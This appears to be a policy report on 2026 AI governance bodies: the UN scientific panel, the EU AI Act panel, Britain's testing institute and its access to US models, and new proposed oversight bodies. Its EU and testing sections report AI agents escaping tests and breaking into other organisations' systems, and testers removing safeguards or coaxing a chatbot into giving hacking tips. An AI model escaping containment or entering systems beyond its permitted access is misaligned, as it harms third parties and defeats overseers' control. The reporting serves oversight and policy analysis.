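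Bengio also runs LawZero and, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, founded Mila. He has served on the Canadian government's AI advisory council as well. Some of this overlap has practical reasons, since few scientists are as well known to governments and a chair who knows both projects can keep them from duplicating each other. But a government that distrusts Bengio has a reason to distrust both projects, and a mistake in one would probably damage the other.

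It is also hard for one person to keep so many roles apart. At the launch, Bengio said several times that the Panel only presents evidence. He then described a scenario in which AI systems design ever better versions of themselves, and said that his role was "to raise a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready". He called the scenario uncertain, but a listener could not easily tell whether the warning came from the Panel or from Bengio himself.

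Tucker and colleagues argue that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt anyone's integrity but object that the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics. The emphasis is less one-sided than they suggest. Most of the seven chapters on findings cover other topics, such as health, jobs, human rights and culture, and the executive summary begins its account of risks with child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and harm to mental health. An explanation would still be useful, particularly to governments that wanted more on the benefits of AI.

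### Responsibility and power

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning designers or objectives. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as machines that people design and that pursue "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped both ideas in 2023, and the EU's AI Act then restored the word "designed". Salvaggio also objects to the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering their users. In his account, the companies' training methods strengthened the habit and executives released the product anyway. He fears that countries without their own AI researchers will adopt the Panel's framing and find it harder to hold anybody responsible.

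Salvaggio has a point about the definition, since legislators do borrow definitions, as EU law did from the OECD. But he goes too far when he calls the people responsible for these harms "effectively absent" from the report. The Panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, in a sentence that Salvaggio quotes with approval, and describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio also traces the definition to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which is hard to establish for a text with 40 authors.

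McNeil criticises the Panel's remedies. The Panel warns that a few firms control advanced AI, but it also encourages poorer countries to adopt AI and attract private investment in infrastructure. A country that follows this advice may build its own data centres but still depend on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The proposed Global Fund could deepen this dependence if it relies on donations from the same companies. McNeil credits the Panel with discussing economic power more directly than earlier UN documents did, but he wanted it to recommend reforms that would redistribute control.

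The Panel is not allowed to do that. It does acknowledge the problem, writing that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. One of its partial answers is open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, so the producer cannot later withdraw access. It concedes that users can also remove the safeguards from such models. McNeil's argument about consistency is stronger. If the Panel can write that a UN fund may help, it could presumably have discussed the evidence on breaking up concentrated markets in equally cautious terms.

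### Who has used the report

According to Mila, the co-chairs present the report as a common baseline of evidence for every government. Its first intended users were the delegations in Geneva. The United Nations expected more than 30 of the Panel's members to attend the Dialogue, and Guterres planned to go too. The UN issued its announcements before the event, so they do not show whether the United States sent a delegation or how senior the other delegations were.

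The Panel's scientists, who may not make recommendations, handed their findings to the Dialogue in Geneva. The UN describes the Dialogue as a forum where governments and others share practices and build common understanding, with no power to regulate. Any binding step therefore has to come from governments acting later, so Ressa was optimistic when she told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". At the launch, a Canadian journalist asked whether companies and governments were willing to work with the Panel or even listen to it, and neither co-chair named one that was. Ressa, speaking for herself, said that if governments did not act, journalists would have to take the facts to citizens.

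The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. This suggests that the Council wants to hear about frontier AI, but it does not show that the Council relies on the Panel for information. The Panel could help with only part of the Council's work, because the Panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

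Academic attention to the report is easier to find than official use. Fudan University's analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), appeared five days after the launch, and *Who Can Say No?* draws on the Panel's point about scattered incident reports, but neither counts as official uptake. By December 2026 the report was only five months old, so ministries had had little time to turn its findings into rules. Officials in countries without AI specialists may also be using it in unpublished internal briefings.

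The Panel is also about to lose its most prominent supporter, Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years. He recommended its members and introduced its first report. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say he is leaving at a critical moment for AI governance. His successor will take over the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat and, unless the General Assembly changes the rules in 2027, will recommend the next 40 members.

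## The European Union's scientific panel: advice with legal effect

The European Union's scientific panel writes mainly for the AI Office in Brussels, which since 2 August 2026 has had the power to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose AI models. The UN Panel, by contrast, writes for all governments, none of which has to respond. By December the EU panel had not published any advice, but its members had contributed questions to formal requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had replied.

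### Sixty experts, most of them European

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act required the European Commission to set up the panel, and the Commission wrote the detailed rules in an implementing regulation of March 2025. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as long as suitable candidates apply. If two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one whose gender is underrepresented.

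Applications to join the panel closed in September 2025. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, described it as one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies before it had any members. The Commission did not appoint them until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Enforcement began two months later.

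The European Commission lists 60 panel members, 47 of them from EU countries, with at least one from each country. The other 13 include a Norwegian and an Icelander, whom the rules count with the members from EU countries. The remaining 11 are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The rules would have allowed a twelfth member in this last group.

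The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had asked for more foreign experts when it commented on the draft rules. It argued that expertise on these risks is scarce everywhere and that Europeans could still keep a majority in the panel's votes. The Commission filled nearly all of those places, so the limit on foreign experts may well have kept some good candidates out.

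The limit is based on members' nationality, not where they work, so it is less restrictive than it looks. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish but belongs to a research centre at the University of Cambridge, as do an Italian and a Spanish member. All three count as Europeans under the rules, even though their centre is in Britain, which has left the EU.

### From an alert to a fine

The panel's strongest instrument is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular general-purpose model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

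The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train a model. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less, based on criteria such as its number of users. The largest models are easy to identify from the computing power used to train them, so an alert on this ground is probably most useful for a smaller model that turns out to be nearly as capable.

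If some panel members believe that a Californian company's new model gives novices usable help with making a biological weapon, they can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. If at least three members want to hear from outsiders, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing, and the Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions.

A majority of the whole panel, 31 of the 60 members, must vote for the alert. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. It can also include evidence the panel gathered itself. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface.

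The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or to close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when it receives a complete answer. The implementing regulation does not require the office to explain why it closed an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's data.

If the AI Office decides to act, it informs the AI Board, where member states sit, and three panel members advise the Commission on the measures. The Office would probably begin by demanding the Californian company's test results. If these were not enough, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do so. It could then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

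A company that breaks the rules or does not cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. An American company faces the same rules as a French one if it offers its model in the EU.

The alert therefore forces a decision but does not determine its outcome. The AI Office can also use all these powers without an alert, and so far it has done so.

### What the panel had done by December 2026

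The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked developers of advanced models about safety, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The panel became involved after AI agents escaped from their tests in a series of incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

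Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

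The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

There is no public record of the panel issuing a qualified alert or an opinion by December 2026. The members first met in person on 23 November, when they were still working out the scope of their initial work on topics such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. The panel may have given an unpublished opinion, because the Commission can withhold advice that would reveal trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests". But the Commission has publicised the panel's smaller contributions, so it would probably have mentioned an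 alert.

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show modest uptake of the panel's advice. The Commission confirms that the AI Office used them in an official act only four months after the panel's appointment. But outsiders cannot see which questions came from the panel, or tell whether the AI Office would have asked them anyway.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

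### Advising a regulator and advising every government

The UN Panel took up the same incidents in its first thematic brief, published in September. The brief described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and warned that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". Guterres endorsed the brief the same day and encouraged experts from AI companies to engage with the Panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

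OpenAI could ignore that brief, but it would find a request from the AI Office harder to ignore, because the request must set a deadline and state the possible fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The EU panel can therefore get evidence that the UN Panel cannot obtain. To seek more data for one of its tasks, the EU panel needs the support of a third of its members, or 20 people, and then the AI Office's agreement.

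But only the panel member in charge of the task and two colleagues may look at data that the panel has requested from a company, and they must keep it confidential. Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN Panel. If he saw a company's unpublished test results through his EU work, he could not share them with the UN Panel. A ministry in Kenya or Brazil can use the UN brief straight away, but it gains little from the EU's questions unless the Commission publishes what it learns.

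The scope of a regulator's law also limits what its advisers can do. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers doubt that it covers agents that escaped during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but only once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

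If the EU's courts reject both arguments, the panel will have much less influence over what companies do before release, when many of the most worrying incidents may occur. The UN Panel could describe the Hugging Face attack without first showing that any law covered it.

### How much the Commission controls

The Commission chooses the panel's members and formally appoints its chair and vice-chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them. The Commission also chooses which members work on each task. It pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. An expert with a full-time job may therefore find it easier to answer the AI Office's questions than to raise an awkward issue in an alert.

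The position of Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, makes the separation between the panel and the AI Office even less clear. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the office had made him its Lead Scientific Adviser by the end of July. The Commission still listed him as a panel member in November. The rules do not expressly forbid such a role, but a company in a dispute with the office could reasonably question the panel's independence if it includes the office's own adviser.

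The Commission's control has limits. The members recommend their own chair and vice-chair, and their nominees, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, both come from outside the Commission. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but it does not list unwelcome advice as a reason. The AI Office also cannot prevent 31 members from voting for an alert. The panel will look more independent if it votes for an alert that the AI Office does not want.

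### Experts from outside the industry

The ban on working for an AI provider keeps out the people who know most about the newest models. The Commission instead offers companies a place in a separate Advisory Forum, alongside academics and civil society groups. The forum has 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Companies can therefore give their views without voting on alerts about themselves or their competitors.

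The ban also applies only while an expert serves on the panel. Miles Brundage, one of the two Americans, and Jacob Hilton, one of the two Britons, both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees understand how a developer operates, but their knowledge of its models quickly goes out of date. Current employees might have helped less than one would expect with this year's incidents, since Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

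Some EU governments think the Union needs more expertise. In November Finland and Estonia called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary had proposed a team of evaluators with security clearance, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. The panel's 60 members can carry out evaluations for the AI Office, but they are part-time advisers, most of them with university jobs, and cannot replace a permanent testing laboratory.

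### American complaints

The American government has complained about EU digital rules in general. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably bring similar complaints about the AI Act.

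The EU can correctly answer that the Act applies equally to European developers such as Mistral AI, and that American experts sit on the panel. But rules for the most capable models will mostly affect American companies as long as they build most of those models. Virkkunen has also pointed out that several American states are investigating the incidents, which makes it harder to present the EU's questions as an attack on American business.

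The threat of retaliation could damage the panel even if Washington never mentions the panel. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups told the Commission that the credibility of the whole system depends on the Commission's willingness to impose penalties. If the Commission withheld penalties to avoid a trade dispute, companies would have less reason to worry about an alert from the panel, however good its evidence.

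So far, the companies have been more cooperative than their government. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but Meta has not. Companies have no seats on the panel, so they cannot boycott it as the seed companies boycotted the agricultural assessment. They could refuse to answer the AI Office and risk a fine, or keep their most advanced models out of Europe and lose the customers there.

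## Foreign testing institutes and American AI companies

An American company can be fined for refusing to answer the EU's AI Office, but it breaks no law if it refuses to let Britain's AI Security Institute test a new model. Developers have still let the Institute, which also helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, test many leading American models before release. In September 2026 the American government asked two of those developers to withhold their newest models from the Institute, but it reversed the request in October.

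### Why testers need the developer's consent

An unreleased model runs only on computers its developer controls, so outsiders cannot test it unless the developer gives them access. An institute could wait for the release and pay for an ordinary account, but by then attackers could have accounts too. The public version also has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. To learn what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards, testers need a version without them, and for most leading American models only the developer can supply one.

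The Institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Even when companies cooperate, the Institute's researchers do not learn how they trained their models, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

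### What Britain offered

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2023 and announced the Institute at Bletchley Park that November. It hired researchers from DeepMind and other leading developers, which helped build trust with the companies, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then agreed to let it evaluate models before deployment.

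The Institute has about 100 staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Apart from senior leaders, nobody at the Institute can earn more than £145,000, and many of the staff turned down much higher pay from AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

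In return for access, the companies get skilled attackers who report the weaknesses they find, which the companies then try to fix. One team at the Institute took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips.

The companies also get confidentiality. The Institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked which developers had given the Institute early access to their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Companies would probably share less if they expected every weakness to be made public. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning how often a company refuses access,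 or whether it fixed the problems testers found.

In April, Anthropic gave the Institute access to Mythos, a model the company was keeping from the public because of its hacking abilities. The Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, told reporters that many countries now wanted to learn from the Institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

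### The American request

Washington began to restrict foreign access in June. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an executive order that month let developers voluntarily give the American government a preview of their most advanced models, ahead of any other "trusted partner". Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

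On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first submitting it to the Institute. Anthropic had never before left the Institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relayed a Financial Times story. Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

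Politico reported later that month that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until American authorities had tested them. This was a request, unlike the formal directive in June. The report came just after both companies launched new models on 22 September. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

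According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The official added that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

The security argument is reasonable. A model that finds unknown software flaws may well find some in American government systems, and the Institute works with Britain's national security agencies. Washington might want to fix those flaws before even an ally learns of them. But this justifies only a delay, and even a short one can prevent the Institute from testing the model before its release.

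It is less clear which companies complied. Mint writes that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request", but its evidence is Mythos 5.1, which came out three weeks before Politico reported the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to the request. That could be true if officials had approached Anthropic privately in August, but there is no public evidence that they did, and Anthropic gave the Institute no explanation. OpenAI declined to comment on the request. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the Institute would not get to test the models launched on 22 September.

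| Model | Launch in 2026 | Early access for the Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos (Anthropic) | April, to selected organisations | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, to selected partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | Yes |

The Institute therefore lost the chance to run at least one test before release, and probably four. It could still examine the models after release, but too late to affect how the companies launched them.

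### Why the request ended

The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately answered questions about it, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the Institute could again test new models. He credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story).

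Both explanations come from London, where ministers have an interest in a diplomatic success. The American government has not given its reasons. Reuters saw a softer American stance on international safety work and noted that Trump's new AI task force had just told developers to report security incidents. Washington may also simply have finished reviewing the September models, in which case its policy of reviewing models first could still be in force, and the next unusually capable model could bring another delay. Narayan was confident about testing the latest models but said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

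Access later resumed, and OpenAI said that the Institute had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The Institute tested it and GPT-6 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both models obtained the target, an administrator's password hash, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

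The Institute cautioned that the network had no human defenders and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers had intended. Even so, on the strength of the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations the same day to revisit their risk assessments. But the results came out on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI had released the model, so early access gave a head start to the British government but not to British companies.

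### Would a law have helped?

The September episode revived an old complaint that the Institute depends on companies to volunteer their models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that such a body "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make independent testing mandatory (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The chair of the House of Commons science committee had already asked, in a letter to Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

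Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. However, such a law would not bind the American government, which showed in June that it was willing to cut off foreign users altogether. If British law required a company to share a model and the American government ordered the company to withhold it, the company would presumably obey the American order, because its offices and most of its computers are in the United States.

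In October the British government promised the Institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money should pay for better tests. The American centre has far less money but is in a stronger position. It has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 led some in Britain to fear that only Washington would review frontier models. The White House has also declined to publish the framework it discussed with the companies, under which it asks them to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. If American reviews replaced British ones, other countries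 would have to trust results they could not check.

The companies themselves have not turned against the Institute. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, told the Bloomberg columnist that the Institute would be "a good candidate" to evaluate models independently.

### A network for measurement

Britain and the United States belong to the same international network of testing bodies, but membership did not protect the Institute's access. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which was its first chair. Members compare methods and run joint tests. They ran the first on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so they did not need a company's consent.

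In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The removal of "safety" cannot be attributed simply to the Americans, because Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name that February, four months before the Commerce Department renamed the American institute. Still, the new title describes work that the Trump administration is willing to do. Governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability even if they disagree about what level is acceptable.

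The network's advice on testing covers methods, and no member has a right to examine another member's models. The US government can therefore help set the technical agenda without obliging American companies to admit foreign testers. The American centre stayed in the network throughout 2026, including the weeks when the White House was asking companies to withhold models from the network's coordinator.

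Kendall said in April that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. These countries can pool their testers, but they would still lack access to models that American companies withhold. They can freely test open models, which anyone can download, but these lag behind the frontier. According to AISI, the British institute, two recent open models did about as well in tests of hacking skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

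### The bodies proposed in autumn 2026

On 21 September, just before the news of the American request, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At its launch, the text listed 22 leaders representing 20 states and the European Commission.

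The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements allowing it. The leaders did not say whether "verification" would include such inspections and named no thresholds. An AI inspectorate would need a comparable agreement with the United States. Without one, it would depend on the same permission that the British institute temporarily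 lost.

Stubb prefers a body inside the UN but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN connection. Støre hopes that the G7 and Britain's presidency of the G20 will take up the idea, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relayed Politico's interviews.

Guterres welcomed the call, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Among the testing network's founding members, the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed at the launch, but those of the other five did not. The same week, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

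Britain's absence is a little surprising, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was calling for "a single set of global principles and standards" that week and plans to make them the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. He has described Britain as an "honest broker" and may have thought that signing would make it harder to act as one with Washington and put the Institute's access at risk.

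In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal for an international body on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel, which is barred from making recommendations, but he signed the letter as an individual.

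The scientists ask anyone who builds or tests such models to adopt strict containment at once, without waiting for the new body. They consider voluntary commitments, such as those six American companies had recently made at the White House, inadequate. The letter's narrow scope could help it gain support, because governments that disagree about the long-term dangers of AI may still agree that a model should not escape from a test and break into somebody else's computers.

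Yann LeCun did not sign the scientists' letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and are little evidence of any threat to human existence. The signatories partly agree about the cause. They describe some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that stronger barriers could have prevented, according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Four days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If she still thinks so, the scientists may struggle to persuade the regulator with the strongest powers to demand incident reports.

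The letter also asks developers to keep frontier models at first on machines with no connection to outside networks. This would make escapes less likely, but it would complicate foreign testing. An institute that normally works over the internet would have to send staff to the developer's premises, and a British team would usually have to ask for American visas as well as the company's consent.

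## The AI for Good Global Commission and the objections of civil society

In autumn 2026, leaders and scientists proposed new international bodies to watch over AI companies. In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, had launched the AI for Good Global Commission, on which company leaders hold most of the seats. Civil society groups asked for seats too, but they had little leverage, and by December there was no public sign that they had received any.

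### Forty-four founding members

The ITU announced the AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July, and its members first met on 8 July at the agency's annual AI for Good summit in Geneva. The co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, is the permanent vice-chair, and her agency provides the secretariat. Unlike the UN Panel, the commission did not need a vote in the General Assembly. The launch announcement, Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), lists 44 founding members but does not identify who chose them.

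Twenty-seven of the 44 run companies, hold senior posts in them or invest in them. They include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and James Manyika of Google, who earlier co-chaired the UN's High-level Advisory Body. OpenAI and Meta have nobody on the list. Many of the other companies, such as Pfizer and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, use AI but are not known for building it.

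Eight members are heads of state or ministers from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. Six work for international organisations and one for the mobile industry's trade association. The last two come from non-profit groups: Eric Salobir, a priest who leads the Human Technology Foundation, and Jesper Brodin, who chairs The B Team, a group founded by business leaders. Nobody on the list represents a university or a human rights organisation. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the American and Chinese governments are also absent.

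Benioff told a reporter that the commission would include people who "represent communities", according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The elected politicians among the members can fairly claim to do so, but it is less clear which other members he meant.

### What the commission is for

The commission cannot make rules. Its *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* gives its purpose as finding practical ways to strengthen trust in AI, support responsible innovation and "enhance human capability". Members meet once a year at the summit and issue "calls to action", short statements of shared priorities with projects attached. Paul Kagame told the first meeting that whatever the members agreed had to produce "tangible and practical outcomes", according to his website.

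Giving companies many seats makes sense for some of this work. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and Vodafone, Orange and MTN, which each have a member on the commission, can build networks for them in a way professors cannot. Axios wrote that the commission would probably have the most success in connecting people.

But the commission also plans to examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed to make AI development responsible. This presumably includes how far governments should regulate AI companies, and several members run companies that would have to obey the rules. The EU bars employees of AI providers from its scientific panel to avoid this kind of conflict of interest.

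The ITU modelled the new commission on the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. Kagame co-chaired that commission too, with the Mexican telecommunications businessman Carlos Slim. Stokel-Walker sees it as a warning about voluntary initiatives, because a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of advocacy. The offline share is weak evidence, because internet use has grown greatly since 2010 and nobody can say how much of that growth the Broadband Commission caused.

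The organisers copied only part of the Broadband Commission's model. That commission had more than 50 members, including experts from academia, according to Genève internationale's *Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, ITU, UNESCO*.

### The open letter

The objections came within days. The *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), expressed concern about the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation". Thirty-seven listed organisations and 11 individuals signed it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the Committee to Protect Journalists and David Kaye, a former UN expert on freedom of expression. Many of the organisations work in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, where the commission hopes to spread the benefits of AI.

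The signatories asked for independent civil society and academic participation in the commission, and for a regular way to contribute expertise to its work. They also wanted the ITU to explain how the commission relates to the UN Panel and the Geneva dialogue. The commission had said only that its work would "complement" theirs. Finally, they asked Bogdan-Martin for a meeting that week, while many of them were in Geneva.

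The signatories mainly argued that the commission was hard to reconcile with the ITU's own history. Since the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), two UN conferences on the internet in 2003 and 2005, the agency has helped to promote the principle that governments and companies should not settle internet policy alone. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, gave Stokel-Walker a more practical reason. She thinks groups working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. If she is right, the commission will learn of failures later than it needs to.

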